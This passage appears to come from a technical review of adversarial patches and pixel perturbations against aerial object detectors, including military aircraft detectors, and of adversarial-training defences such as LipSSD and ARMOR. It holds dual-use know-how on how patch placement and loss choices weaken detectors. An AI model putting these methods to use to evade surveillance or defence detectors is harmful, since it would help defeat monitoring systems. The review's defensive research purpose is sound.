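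Liu and colleagues tested the patches only digitally, scaling each one to a fixed share of the ship. Scaling physical patches this way would be difficult, because a patch might be a metre or two across on a launch but many metres across on a container ship. The tests also excluded objects that covered less than 0.05% of the image, or about 205 pixels in a 640 × 640 image, so the results do not cover the smallest and most distant ships.

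### Patches on and around cars

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared patches on a car with patches around it. They used YOLOv3, which predicts upright boxes, and trained it first on everyday photographs and then on overhead images of cars. Their white-box attack lowers the detector's objectness score, which measures its confidence that a box contains an object. Success therefore means a missed car or a less confident detection, not an error in the predicted angle.

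Woo and Lee placed patches in three ways, as a single sheet on the car's roof, as three strips around the car in the shape of the Greek letter Π, and as two strips, one on each side of the car. For the digital tests, they pasted the patches into images of a street filmed from a height of about 40 metres. They left out their second location, a car park, because patches on closely parked cars would have interfered with one another.

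They used two measures of success. One was mAP, and the other was the average objectness reduction rate (AORR), the average share of its objectness score that a car loses:

```
AORR = average over detected cars of (s − s′) / s
```

Here, s is a car's score without the patch, and s′ is its score with the patch. A stronger attack gives a lower mAP and a higher AORR.

| Placement | Pattern | mAP | AORR |
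|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | | 56.22 | |
| Roof | Random | 20.01 | 29.06% |
| Roof | Optimised | 5.98 | 72.59% |
| Roof | Optimised with simulated weather | 4.10 | 53.76% |
| Three strips | Random | 27.28 | 20.65% |
| Three strips | Optimised | 7.46 | 85.51% |
| Three strips | Optimised with simulated weather | 4.93 | 79.37% |
| Two strips | Random | 39.65 | 15.66% |
| Two strips | Optimised | 10.85 | 67.43% |
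| Two strips | Optimised with simulated weather | 5.54 | 66.46% |

Woo and Lee conclude that the three strips are the best placement in digital tests and that simulating weather during optimisation doesn't help. Both conclusions depend on AORR. By mAP, the roof patch did slightly more damage than the strips, and the patches optimised with simulated weather were stronger in all three placements. When Woo and Lee added simulated weather to the test images, these patches were again stronger by mAP but weaker by AORR.

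A random sheet on the roof lowered mAP by 36 points, 72% of the drop that the optimised sheet caused. Most of the roof patch's effect therefore came from covering the roof with any pattern, although Woo and Lee attribute the damage mainly to the optimised pattern. The random pattern accounted for 59% of the drop with three strips and 37% with two. Optimisation mattered more for the ships in HRSC2016, where a random patch caused less than a fifth of the drop.

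With the roof patch optimised for weather, cars kept on average 46% of their objectness, yet mAP fell to 4.10. If the patch had removed half of the cars and left the others alone, mAP should have fallen by only about half. The rest of the drop could come from false alarms, misplaced boxes, or surviving cars ranking below the detector's existing mistakes. The published scores don't separate these effects, so the experiment doesn't show whether a patch can make the box inaccurate while leaving the detection in place.

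### What changed outside the computer

The physical tests used printed patches and three cars, on a street and in a car park. A drone filmed the car park from about 60 metres. Frames with and without a patch can't match exactly, because the light changes and the camera and car move. Woo and Lee therefore report the average objectness with the patch divided by the average without it. A ratio of 0.2 means that the car's average score with the patch was a fifth of its average without it.

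On the street, the roof patch gave ratios from 0.197 to 0.343 across parked and moving cars in sun and shade. With the car parked in the sun, it gave 0.251 and 0.285 in two sets of measurements, while the strips gave 0.429 and 0.748. The roof patch therefore did better than the strips in the physical tests, reversing their order by AORR in the digital tests. The roof patch was less reliable in the car park, where its ratios were 0.208, 0.509 and 0.746, the last meaning that the car lost only a quarter of its score.

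Woo and Lee suggest that a roof patch works better because it moves with the car and stays aligned with it, whereas small placement errors change how the strips around a car line up with it. This is the alignment problem that DGA addresses, but it involves position as well as angle. The evidence for the strips is thin, consisting of two measurements on parked cars. *CBA* (2023) reaches the opposite conclusion about aerial detectors, reporting that background patches that don't cover the target work well in the physical world, while patches on the target have only a slight effect.

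The physical figures may not be new evidence either. The table that contains them cites *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, who also installed patches on and near real cars. Woo and Lee describe the printing and filming as part of their own evaluation, so it is unclear where the measurements came from. The two papers therefore can't safely be treated as independent evidence.

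Woo and Lee report the physical results by lighting and motion but not by the car's heading or the camera's direction, which matter most for a directional target. The three strips are arranged with a closed end and an open end, so a camera arriving from the opposite side would see the pattern upside down. They applied random rotations during optimisation to cover changes of viewpoint, but the physical tests don't show how well that worked.

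### Patches on aircraft

Several experiments have tested attacks on detectors of aircraft, which also have headings. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) reports digital and physical tests of patches for aircraft. The detectors' average precision fell by up to 87.86% under white-box attack and 85.48% under black-box attack.

*ColorFD* (2026) gives some evidence that a patch's position relative to the aircraft matters. Its black-box attack either searches freely for good patch positions or starts from key regions of the aircraft. The two versions were compared on twin-engine jets with engines under the wings, using the same total patch area, and starting from key regions gave the stronger attack on one-stage detectors. An attacker using these regions would need to know the aircraft's heading to find them in an image, just as DGA needs a car's heading.

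*Adversarial Attacks Against AI-Powered Object Detection in Low-Altitude Defense* comes closer to attacking the box itself, because its loss includes the detector's localisation as well as its classification. On MAR20, a dataset of military aircraft, its patches succeeded in 78.86% of cases on average against the YOLOv8 family, but success meant missed or false detections, not wrong angles. The localisation loss of Sun and colleagues pushes predicted boxes off their targets, but it could not attack the angle either, because their detectors predict upright boxes.

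### Why these tests would miss a turned box

Even if one of these patches had rotated a predicted box, the usual scores might not have shown it. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide has an aspect ratio of 2.5, so by the overlap formula for rotated boxes, its predicted angle can be wrong by about 34° before the match fails at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and by about 13° at 0.75.

These attacks also lower the detection score, whereas a patch meant to rotate the box would have to keep the score high enough for the detector to report the car.

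SJTU-4K would be a good dataset for finding such errors because testers could use its 360° labels to detect a reversed heading as well as a partial turn, provided that the detector predicts heading. Testers could also measure angle errors in physical experiments without the matching clean frames that Woo and Lee lacked, because they can label the car's true heading in the patched frame. They would still need frames of the same car with a blank or random sheet on its roof, to separate the effect of the optimised pattern from that of covering the roof.

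## Adversarial training against pixel perturbations

At a budget of 8, ordinary PGD cut Oriented R-CNN's mAP50 from 83.3 to 10.0. Adversarial training is the usual defence against such attacks, but a limited search found no Oriented R-CNN, RoI Transformer or oriented YOLO model trained this way. The nearest result concerns clouds rather than attacks. *NIRNet* (2025) scored 2.16 mAP points above Oriented R-CNN on Hazy-DIOR, a set of aerial images with varying amounts of cloud. The evidence on adversarial training comes from detectors with upright boxes, so it is only indirect evidence about predicting a box's angle.

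### The objective and the training loop

Adversarial training looks for network weights that make the loss small on the worst version of each training image that an attacker could produce within the budget. For a detector with class, box and angle terms, the objective is

```
min_ψ  average over (x, y) of  [ max_x'  L(x', y; ψ) ]     with |x' − x| ≤ ε at every pixel value
```

Here L is the weighted sum of the three terms, as in ordinary training, ψ is the network's weights, x is a training image, y is its labels and x' is the attacked image. The inner maximization finds the attack, and the outer minimization trains the network against it. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so in practice training approximates it with a few gradient steps. If those steps find only weak perturbations, the network learns to resist only weak ones.

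Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, carried this method over from image classification to detection. They worked mainly with SSD, a one-stage detector with upright boxes, so their loss has a class term and a box term but no angle term. For each batch of images, their procedure is as follows:

1. Add random noise within the budget to each image.
2. From that noisy image, take one step of size ε in the direction that raises the class loss, and clip the result to the budget.
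3. Go back to the same noisy image and take one step that raises the box loss instead.
4. Compute the total loss on both attacked images and keep the one with the higher loss.
5. Update the weights to lower the total loss on the image kept.

An oriented detector would need another attacked image, computed with the angle loss, between steps 3 and 4. The proposal stage of Oriented R-CNN has no angle term, so the attack there would have to compute the angle from the decoded box.

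### Why the losses get in each other's way

The obvious inner attack, which raises the total loss, can leave one of the outputs unaffected because the same pixel change may raise one loss and lower another. Suppose that raising one pixel by one unit changes the class loss by 3 and the angle loss by −2, and raising a second pixel by one unit changes them by −1 and 2. The gradient of the summed loss is 1 for both pixels, so an attack on the sum raises both by ε. This raises the class loss by 2ε and leaves the angle loss unchanged. An attack on the angle loss alone would lower the first pixel by ε and raise the second by ε, which would raise the angle loss by 4ε.

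Zhang and Wang found this kind of conflict in a trained SSD. The gradients of the class and box losses differed in size and often in direction. The conflict was only partial, since an attack on either loss also damaged the other output. They also plotted many attacked versions of one image in two dimensions, and the group made with the class loss partly overlapped the group made with the box loss. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2022) reports a similar plot for YOLOv4, which also has an objectness loss. In that plot, the class and box groups did not overlap, and the objectness group overlapped a little with each. These plots are weak evidence about the size of a conflict, though, because they reduce all of an image's pixel values to two coordinates.

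*Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) found that training on attacks against the total loss worked about as well as, or worse than, training on attacks against the class loss alone. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) adds that each loss in the total is unbounded, so one can grow until it dominates the others. To prevent this, it clips each loss at a set maximum.

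Zhang and Wang compared the options on PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs. Scores are mAP50, and the perturbation budget is 8. Each row after the first shows results for an SSD that they trained on a different kind of attacked image.

| Images used in training | Clean | Class attack | Box attack | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Attacks on the class loss | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 |
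| Attacks on the box loss | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 |
| Attacks on the total loss | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| Worse of class and box attacks | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 |

Training on the worse of two separate attacks, one on the class loss and one on the box loss, beat training on attacks against the total loss in every column. This is slightly surprising, because all the attacks share the same budget, so a perfect attack on the total loss would always find an image at least as bad as either. A single gradient step is far from a perfect attack, which may explain part of the gap. Zhang and Wang attribute the gap to interference between the two gradients, and the low clean score in the total-loss row suggests that the mixed perturbations were also poor training data.

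In the single-loss rows, the detector trained on class attacks resisted box attacks better than the one trained on box attacks (32.2 to 26.5). Training on attacks against one output can therefore help a detector resist attacks against another, probably because the outputs share most of the network. This is the main reason to hope that ordinary adversarial training would also protect a predicted angle.

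### An angle attack would seldom be the worst one

Adding an angle attack to Zhang and Wang's procedure might change little, because step 4 keeps only the image with the highest total loss. If a class attack lowers a detector's probability for a ship from 0.9 to 0.01, the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, rises from 0.1 to 4.6. If an angle attack turns the same ship's box by a full 90° and leaves the class loss at 0.3, the smooth L1 angle loss is 1.07 and the total is about 1.4. The procedure would discard this angle attack, although it is the strongest possible angle attack, unless the angle weight λ_θ exceeded about 4.

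With plain smooth L1, the boundary discontinuity could also make the training loop keep an image whose predicted box is almost right. A periodic loss avoids this.

The trainer could avoid the selection problem in several ways. The simplest is to pick one of the three losses at random for each image, which needs no tuning and would put an angle attack on about a third of the training images. Clipping each loss, as *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* does, would reduce the class loss enough that the others could be selected too. The trainer could also use a larger λ_θ when choosing the image than when updating the weights. All of these are untested for oriented boxes.

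Training on attacked images also conflicts with training on clean ones. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) compared an ordinary SSD with one trained by Zhang and Wang's method. The adversarially trained model was less accurate on clean images in both class and location, and under attack its locations held up much better than its classes. The paper proposes RobustDet, a detector whose filters adapt to each image, so that clean and attacked images need not share all of them. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* separates the two kinds of image less drastically, in the batch normalisation layers, which rescale features using statistics gathered over many images. It keeps separate statistics for clean images, class attacks and box attacks. An angle attack would presumably need its own set.

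### What the training costs

Ordinary training makes one forward and one backward pass through the network for each image. A 10-step inner attack adds ten of each, since every step needs a fresh gradient, so adversarial training takes about 11 times as much computation. Attacking three losses separately for ten steps each would take about 31 times as much as ordinary training, plus a few forward passes to compare the results. A 12-hour training run would take five and a half days with a single 10-step attack and more than two weeks with three.

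Zhang and Wang limited the computation by taking only one step per loss, which requires three backward passes instead of one. A known risk of single-step training is that the network may resist single-step attacks but still fail against longer ones. To check for this, they attacked the trained models with PGD at increasing numbers of steps, and the scores stayed roughly level.

Adversarial training takes more computation on aerial imagery because the images are larger. Zhang and Wang's SSD takes images of 300 × 300 pixels, and a 1,024-pixel DOTA tile has almost 12 times as many pixels. Image size was a problem even in testing for Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026). In *LipSSD*, they enlarged their images to 1,024 × 1,024 to help with small objects, then found it impractical to attack all 52,000 images of one test set, so they attacked 1,000. The computation required may be part of the reason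 nobody seems to have published an adversarially trained oriented detector, though this is a guess.

### Training studies on aerial images

The most detailed aerial results come from consistency regularisation, a 2023 method tested only on upright boxes. Its detector is an SSD that uses some of RobustDet's ideas. Each early layer mixes several filters using weights computed from the image, so the network can process clean and attacked images in partly different ways. The new version also computes separate weights for input channels, output channels and positions within the filter, which cut trainable parameters from 114.73 million to 41.63 million.

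Further along, a decoder is trained to rebuild the clean image from the features, using two extra losses. One penalises differences between the rebuilt image and the clean one. The other, which gives the method its name, penalises differences between the class probabilities the detector assigns to the two images. Training mixes clean and attacked images, and selects the attacked ones as Zhang and Wang do, by keeping the more damaging of a class attack and a box attack.

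The developers tested the detector on HRSC2016 with ships as a single class. The PGD attacks ran for 20 steps with a budget of 8, and DAG ran for 150 steps. The CWA attack is designed to change the result for every object in the image. All scores are mAP50.

| Detector (upright boxes) | Clean | PGD on class | PGD on box | CWA | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustDet | 81.0 | 10.9 | 11.6 | 11.1 | 13.5 |
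| With consistency regularisation | about 83.2 | 15.4 | 16.6 | 15.7 | 19.5 |

The new method is better in every column, but under attack it still loses about four fifths of its clean score. Its developers concede that accuracy under attack is too low for practical use. They report that the consistency loss improved the score under DAG by 35.87%, which fits the other results only if it is a relative gain, from about 14.3 to 19.5 points.

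The score on clean images is the more impressive result. This detector lost very little clean accuracy on ships, while Zhang and Wang's training reduced SSD's clean accuracy on PASCAL VOC by a third. The difference may only reflect a different balance between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang and Wang's SSD scored 29.1 under a class attack, almost twice the 15.4 here, although a comparison between everyday photographs and ships can only be rough.

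In their summary, the developers report gains over RobustDet under attack of at most 4.34 points on UCAS-AOD and between 1.3 and 1.6 points on DIOR, the other two aerial datasets. Detection under attack was worse for vehicles than for aircraft in UCAS-AOD. In individual images, the developers found that attacks on tightly packed ships and cars left several overlapping boxes in the wrong places. An oriented detector would have the same problem, as well as errors in the angle.

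HRSC2016 is small for adversarial training, with 436 training images. *ARMOR* (2026), which addresses scarce aerial data, uses masked backgrounds and random patches instead of adversarial training.

Ci, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-task class-aware adversarial training for remote sensing object detection robustness*, also appear to have tested upright boxes, since they used DIOR instead of DIOR-R, the version with oriented labels, and list class, box regression and confidence as the outputs their method covers. The inner attack maximises a loss combining all three, and a class-aware term balances robustness between common and rare categories. They report that the method resists white-box and black-box attacks on PASCAL VOC and DIOR, with large gains in mAP under PGD and high accuracy on clean images. These results can't be compared with those on HRSC2016 because the abstract gives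 neither the size of the gains nor the perturbation budget.

Balancing is worth keeping for oriented detectors, across aspect ratios as well as classes. Because planes are a small share of DOTA's objects, a training loop that averaged over objects would include few angle attacks on them.

In *Structured Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning for Robust Object Detection in Remote Sensing Images*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2024) add attacks to an earlier stage of training, before the network learns to detect anything. In this stage, the network learns general features from unlabelled images by filling in hidden parts, a technique called masked image modelling. Zhang and colleagues then train the detector in the normal way, with or without further attacks. On three datasets, they report both higher clean accuracy and higher robustness, including when the later training used no attacks. Their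 abstract mentions neither oriented boxes nor angles, so this is also indirect evidence.

If that result holds up, it would reduce the computation needed, because a laboratory could generate the attacks once and reuse the pretrained network in many detectors, including oriented ones. An oriented detector's angle branch would still begin untrained and would learn from clean images unless the later training also included attacks.

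*A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (Mei, Lian and colleagues, 2023) benchmarks existing detectors but doesn't train them to resist attack. Its DOTA rankings include no oriented detectors, and they cover patch attacks and natural noise such as fog and rain, not pixel perturbations.

The benchmark is more narrowly useful for showing that rankings change with the kind of disturbance. YOLOv5 came first on clean images and under six of the seven kinds of natural noise, and second under the seventh. A different detector led under each of four patch attacks, and YOLOv5 was outside the top five under two of them. The advice that He and colleagues drew from corrupted images may therefore not hold under attack. Attack strength also matters in the benchmark's image classification tests, where the models differed enough to rank under PGD but all scored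 below 0.05% under another white-box attack.

### Checking a defence against an attack on the box

Few training studies report separately how well a defence resists attacks on the class and attacks on the box. *LipSSD* does, for upright boxes and mostly in ordinary photographs, and its results show why separate tests are necessary.

Lébé and colleagues limit how much the network's output can change when the image changes. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. The constants of successive layers multiply, so a network made of layers with a constant of 1 also has a constant of at most 1. They rebuilt SSD's backbone and class head largely from such layers but left the box head unchanged, because it is still unclear how well constrained networks can predict continuous quantities. Training needs no attacked images. It took about twice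 as long as for an ordinary SSD, but the design does not slow detection.

Some versions were also trained with Zhang and Wang's method, using a small training budget. The table shows mAP50 on PASCAL VOC. SLipSSD is a looser variant of LipSSD with better clean accuracy. The mislabelling attack is meant to make the detector report the wrong class.

| Detector (upright boxes) | Clean | Class attack | Box attack | DAG | Mislabelling |
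|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 78.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| SSD, adversarially trained | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 15.1 | 38.4 |
| SLipSSD | 65.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 0.7 | 13.6 |
| SLipSSD, adversarially trained | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 53.7 |

The budget of 5 in this table is on a different scale from the one used so far. Lébé and colleagues limit the square root of the summed squared changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a 300 × 300 colour image, a budget of 5 would change each value by about 2.5 on the 0 to 255 scale. A change of 8 to every value would be about 16 on their scale. The attacks in this table are therefore smaller in total than those of Zhang and Wang, although an attacker can concentrate them on one object.

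The adversarially trained SSD did slightly better than the constrained version against the class and box attacks used in training, but the constrained version did better, by up to 15 points, against attacks that were new to both. The second result is more relevant to angle attacks, which would be new to any detector trained on class and box attacks. However, none of the new attacks targeted a part of the box, as an angle attack does.

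On PASCAL VOC, every detector in the table lost more accuracy to the class attack than to the box attack. The box attack reduced accuracy more on LARD, a dataset of flight-simulator images taken from an approaching aircraft, most of which show one very small runway. Lébé and colleagues also applied their constraints to FCOS and attacked both versions with a budget of 1. The ordinary FCOS fell from 96.5 to 16.0 under the class attack and to 2.2 under the box attack. The constrained version fell from 88.8 to 67.1 and 37.4, respectively.

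Testing only the class attack would have made the constrained FCOS look almost twice as robust as it was. A likely cause is that the runways are small, and a shift of a few pixels is enough to stop a small predicted box from matching the true one. Aerial images contain many objects that small. Thin ships are just as sensitive to errors in angle, so a defence for oriented detectors needs testing against attacks on the angle, as this one needed testing against attacks on the box.

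Protecting one of a detector's outputs may also protect another. Lébé and colleagues varied a setting that applies only to the class loss, and this also changed how well the detector resisted attacks on the box. They suggest that the setting works by changing the features in the shared backbone.

In an oriented version of LipSSD the angle would come from the box head, which has no constraint. Suppose instead that a designer could give the angle output a known constant L, and that the detector predicted the angle as a point on a circle, (cos 2θ, sin 2θ), with a vector of length 1. A perturbation of size ε could then move that point by at most Lε, and the box could turn by at most

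```
Δ_max = ½ · arcsin( L · ε )        for L · ε < 1
```

If only the box's angle changed, a ship with r = 5 would keep its match at an IoU threshold of 0.5 as long as Lε stayed below 0.52, with ε on Lébé and colleagues' scale. The guarantee is weaker if the vector is shorter. It does not apply to a detector that outputs θ as a plain number, because that number has to jump at the end of its range. It is unknown whether a network with such a small L could still predict angles accurately.

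### What may carry over to an angle

Adversarial training may give the angle some protection because all of these detectors use one shared backbone to compute the features for every output, and attacks on one output usually damage the others. Training that makes the features steadier should make the angle steadier too. Zhang and Wang found that training on class attacks protected against box attacks better than training on box attacks did. This supports the argument directly, though only for position and size.

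The scores are unlikely to carry over to oriented detectors, because the same shift lowers the IoU of an upright box around a thin object much less than that of an oriented one. For example, a ship 100 pixels long and 20 wide, lying at 45° to the image's edges, has a square upright box about 85 pixels on a side. If an attack shifts the predicted box by 10 pixels across the ship, the upright box still has an IoU of 0.72 and counts as correct, while an oriented box has an IoU of 0.33 and counts as a miss. An oriented detector with the same backbone and the same training would therefore probably score below the upright one's 15 to 20 points under attack on HRSC2016.

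Clean accuracy may also fall more. Adversarial training discourages the network from relying on faint detail, which it may need to estimate the angle of a small vehicle. If adversarial training doubled Oriented R-CNN's average angle error of 3.0°, ships with r = 5 would be close to losing their matches at an IoU threshold of 0.75 even without an attack.

How a detector encodes the angle could determine how well adversarial training works. The training pushes the network to give nearly the same output for every image within the perturbation budget, but a detector that outputs θ directly must change its output sharply near the ends of the angle range, where the correct value jumps. Both requirements can be met in principle at ε = 8, because turning a ship by even 2° changes the pixels along its edges by much more than 8. But the training still discourages the steep response the network needs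 there, so encoding the angle as a point on a circle, which avoids the jump, seems the better choice.

The training recipe matters too, perhaps more than the choice of defence. When Lébé and colleagues followed Zhang and Wang's original 2019 recipe for SSD with batch normalisation, the detector scored 46.6 on clean images and 7.5 under a class attack. Their version without batch normalisation scored 64.1 and 16.8. They seem to have also changed the optimiser, so removing batch normalisation may not account for all of the improvement. Most oriented detectors use ResNet-50, which contains batch normalisation throughout, so someone who copied the 2019 recipe onto Oriented R-CNN might get a poor result that has little to do with angles.

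### Which defences faced an adaptive attack

Pure adversarial training adds no new component to the detector, so a long PGD attack on the network's own losses is already close to an adaptive attack. Zhang and Wang come nearest to passing this test. Their models remained robust as they increased the number of steps, and also against DAG and the proposal-network attack RAP, neither used in training. The test covers only the outputs that the attack targets, so for an oriented detector trained on class and box attacks, the natural adaptive attack would use an angle loss that holds the box's centre and side lengths fixed.

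Consistency regularisation needed testing against attacks designed for it. An attacker who knew the design could try to keep the filter weights at the values they take for clean images, so that an attacked image is processed with the wrong filters, or could target the decoder's reconstruction. The tests used PGD, CWA and DAG, none of which targets these parts. The gain over RobustDet was only about five points, and an attack written for the new design might erase it.

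Ci and colleagues report resistance to PGD and to black-box attacks, which is a useful start, but they do not test an attack designed for their method. The kind of pretraining that Zhang and colleagues propose adds no extra component to the finished detector, so a long white-box attack on that detector would be a sufficient test if it targeted every output.

Lébé and colleagues used long attacks, with 40 steps for PGD, 100 for DAG, and 50 for the mislabelling attack and its relatives, so that the attacks would use up the whole budget on every model. They ran the PGD attacks on the class and on the box separately. An attacker could run both and keep whichever result did more damage to each image, so robust accuracy against that attacker can't be higher than the lower of the two scores. For the adversarially trained SLipSSD, that is at most 13.2, although it scores 31.9 under the box attack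 alone.

A transfer attack is an easy further check that can expose a weak white-box attack, as it did for FFA on Gliding Vertex. Zhang and Wang tested their defended SSD with images perturbed on other backbones and on three other detector designs, and concluded that it resisted these attacks.

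## Adversarial training against patches

Training against printed patches uses the same min-max objective as training against pixel perturbations, but changes what the inner attack may do. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lets the attack change only the pixel values inside the patches, each by at most β, which can be as large as the full range of 255. Any object in the image may carry a patch.

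A perturbation of ε = 8 leaves a ship plainly visible, so a good enough detector could still find it, but a large patch may hide too much of the ship for it to be detected. When Li and colleagues doubled the width of their training patches, average precision fell from 78.3 to 63.4 under a patch attack and from 50.8 to 24.6 under an attack that covers a person's whole outfit. They suspect that the larger patches erased too much of the objects.

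The inner attack also needs a position for each patch. Testing ten positions on each of 30 parked cars, one at a time, would take 300 passes through the network for a single image. *IPG* (2025) concludes that the number of possible placements makes it impractical to generate a new patch at every training step. Li and colleagues instead put a patch at a random position in each box, divide the patch into 64 squares and keep the half with the strongest gradients, which takes one backward pass. They also set β to 64 in training, well below the value for an unlimited patch.

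Random placement is also meant to keep the detector from using the patch to find the box, which it could learn to do if the patch always sat at the same point in the box. An oriented detector could learn the angle in the same way. Rotating the pattern with the vehicle, as the Direction-Guided Attack does, makes sense for an attacker, but a detector trained on such patches might infer θ from their edges and then do worse on objects without a patch.

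### Overfitting to patches and to images

When generating new patches throughout training takes too much compute, trainers can reuse a fixed set, but the detector may then learn those patterns instead of how to handle patches in general. *TRACE*, which proposes a method for fine-tuning detectors against patches, describes this as a common failure of conventional adversarial training, particularly in scenes with several objects. Most aerial images contain several objects.

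Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN, which predicts upright boxes, on everyday photographs, then tested how well it detected people carrying a patch from a different attack.

| Images used in training | Average precision under the patch attack |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 37.3 |
| Patches only | 35.4 |
| Pixel perturbations over the whole image only | 56.1 |
| Patches and pixel perturbations | 72.8 |
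| The same, with patch squares chosen by gradient | 77.6 |

Training on patches alone did no better than ordinary training, while training on faint changes to the whole image helped a good deal.

A detector can also overfit to its training images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed that image classifiers under adversarial training reach their best robust accuracy partway through and then get worse, an effect they call robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the error rate on attacked test images rose from a low of 43.2% to 51.4% by the end of training. On the much larger ImageNet, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. No other remedy they tried consistently beat stopping training early.

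Early stopping requires held-out images to detect when robustness peaks. A team with a few hundred labelled frames from one camera can hold out few of them, and frames from the same video as the training data may be too similar to it to reveal overfitting. Nobody appears to have measured robust overfitting in aerial detectors.

### How ARMOR trains a detector

*ARMOR* is motivated by this shortage. According to the paper, raw aerial footage is plentiful, but altitude, camera geometry and lighting differ between sites, so someone has to label a new set of images by hand for each one. The method aims to gain robustness from those labels alone. Its training patches contain random pixels instead of optimised ones, so strictly speaking it isn't adversarial training.

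The main experiment used YOLOv3, pretrained on overhead images of cars. The developers fine-tuned it on 780 frames of one street and tested it on the remaining 63 frames of the same footage, which *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* had introduced. For each training image, they made ten copies with random weather effects. Training then had three phases:

1. Fine-tune the detector on the street images in the ordinary way.
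2. Paint everything outside the labelled boxes black, put a patch of random pixels in the middle of each box, and continue training. The random pixels change every epoch.
3. Continue on a mixture of the blacked-out images and the original ones.

The third phase corrects a side effect of the second. A detector trained only on blacked-out images can learn that anything not black is a car, and then report cars all over an ordinary photograph.

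ARMOR uses upright boxes, both with YOLOv3 and in a later test with the small YOLOv11n model, and doesn't measure angle error. Its main score is the average confidence the detector assigns to the true cars. It also reports average precision, and both scores run from 0 to 1.

### Results on the street images

The patch goes on the car's roof and is meant to lower the detector's confidence. For the transfer attack, the developers optimised it on the detector before fine-tuning, and for the adaptive attack, on the defended detector. Each cell below gives results on clean images, under the transfer attack and under the adaptive attack.

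| Training | Average confidence | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.89 / 0.18 / 0.11 | 0.98 / 0.39 / 0.27 |
| With weather effects | 0.96 / 0.36 / 0.14 | 1.00 / 0.99 / 0.95 |
| With weather and random patches | 0.96 / 0.52 / 0.25 | 1.00 / 0.92 / 0.92 |
| The same, plus the blacked-out phase | 0.81 / 0.76 / 0.59 | 0.64 / 0.47 / 0.30 |
| The same, plus the mixed phase instead | 0.94 / 0.78 / 0.49 | 1.00 / 0.99 / 0.86 |
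| ARMOR (all three phases) | 0.92 / 0.73 / 0.62 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.97 |

ARMOR scored far higher on confidence than the other defences tested. Under the adaptive attack, scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.30 for randomised smoothing (which combines predictions from many noisy copies of an image), PAD (which looks for patches and masks them), SHIELD (which uses JPEG compression) and plain fine-tuning with weather effects.

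Under the adaptive attack, the detector with only weather effects had an average confidence of 0.14, but its average precision was 0.95, close to ARMOR's 0.97. Average precision depends on the order of the scores, so the patched cars must still have ranked above nearly all the false alarms. The usual cut-off of 0.5 would have hidden most of these cars, but a much lower one would have recovered most of them on these 63 images. An operator might not know in advance how low to set it, and busier scenes could produce more false alarms. ARMOR therefore clearly helps keep scores above a fixed cut-off, but it is much less clear that it makes cars easier to tell from their surroundings.

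A high confidence score can also be misleading. The detector whose training stopped after the blacked-out phase had a confidence score of 0.59 under the adaptive attack, but its average precision was 0.30 because it also reported cars that weren't there. The table doesn't include results for blacked-out backgrounds without random patches, so the effect of masking alone remains unknown.

ARMOR's developers give no figures for ordinary adversarial training. They tried fine-tuning with Zhang and Wang's method and with a method for transferring robustness between models, but called the result "highly unstable", with poor scores in every setting, and left it out. The failure may be due to scarce data or to the training recipe. Lébé and colleagues got poor results when they followed Zhang and Wang's recipe on a network with batch normalisation, which YOLOv3 also uses. Li and colleagues started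 from a backbone that had already undergone adversarial training, but ARMOR's developers argue that such models may not be available. It is still unknown whether ARMOR beats well-tuned adversarial training on 780 images.

### Stronger adaptive attacks

The developers varied the adaptive attack to try to lower ARMOR's score of 0.62 further. A different optimiser weakened the attack, giving a score of 0.66. Optimising the patch on ordinary street images instead of the training mixture lowered the score to 0.57, as did targeting the final probability instead of the raw output. Lowering the average score of all detections instead of the highest one gave 0.52. Starting the patch from random pixels instead of from the transfer patch gave 0.48, the lowest result.

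These appear to be separate changes to one attack, so an attacker who combined the three or four helpful ones might do better. Even 0.48 is well above what the other defences achieved. The test was easier in one respect for smoothing, PAD and SHIELD, because the developers reused the patch optimised on the fine-tuned detector instead of optimising one against the added defence.

Patches placed around a car barely affected ARMOR, which scored 0.78. But this was only a transfer attack, because an adaptive version would have needed over 600 times as much computation as the one for the roof. Attacks that place patches around the target should interest port owners, who can paint the quay, more than ship owners.

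### Other sites and printed patches

ARMOR kept most of its advantage when conditions changed. With random weather added to the test images, it scored 0.54 under the adaptive attack, compared with about 0.35 for the fine-tuned detector. The table gives average confidence in the other tests.

| Test | Fine-tuned: clean → attacked | ARMOR: clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Car park filmed by a moving drone, adaptive attack | 0.94 → 0.43 | 0.90 → 0.71 |
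| YOLOv11n, patch optimised on YOLOv3 | 0.66 → 0.55 | 0.68 → 0.68 |
| Printed patch on real cars, transfer attack | 0.96 → 0.38 | 0.92 → 0.75 |
| Printed patch on moving toy cars, transfer attack | 0.95 → 0.23 | 0.65 → 0.59 |

The YOLOv11n result suggests the method also works for detectors small enough to run on a drone, since YOLOv11n has about 3 million parameters, compared with over 60 million for YOLOv3. The car park dataset has only 541 images.

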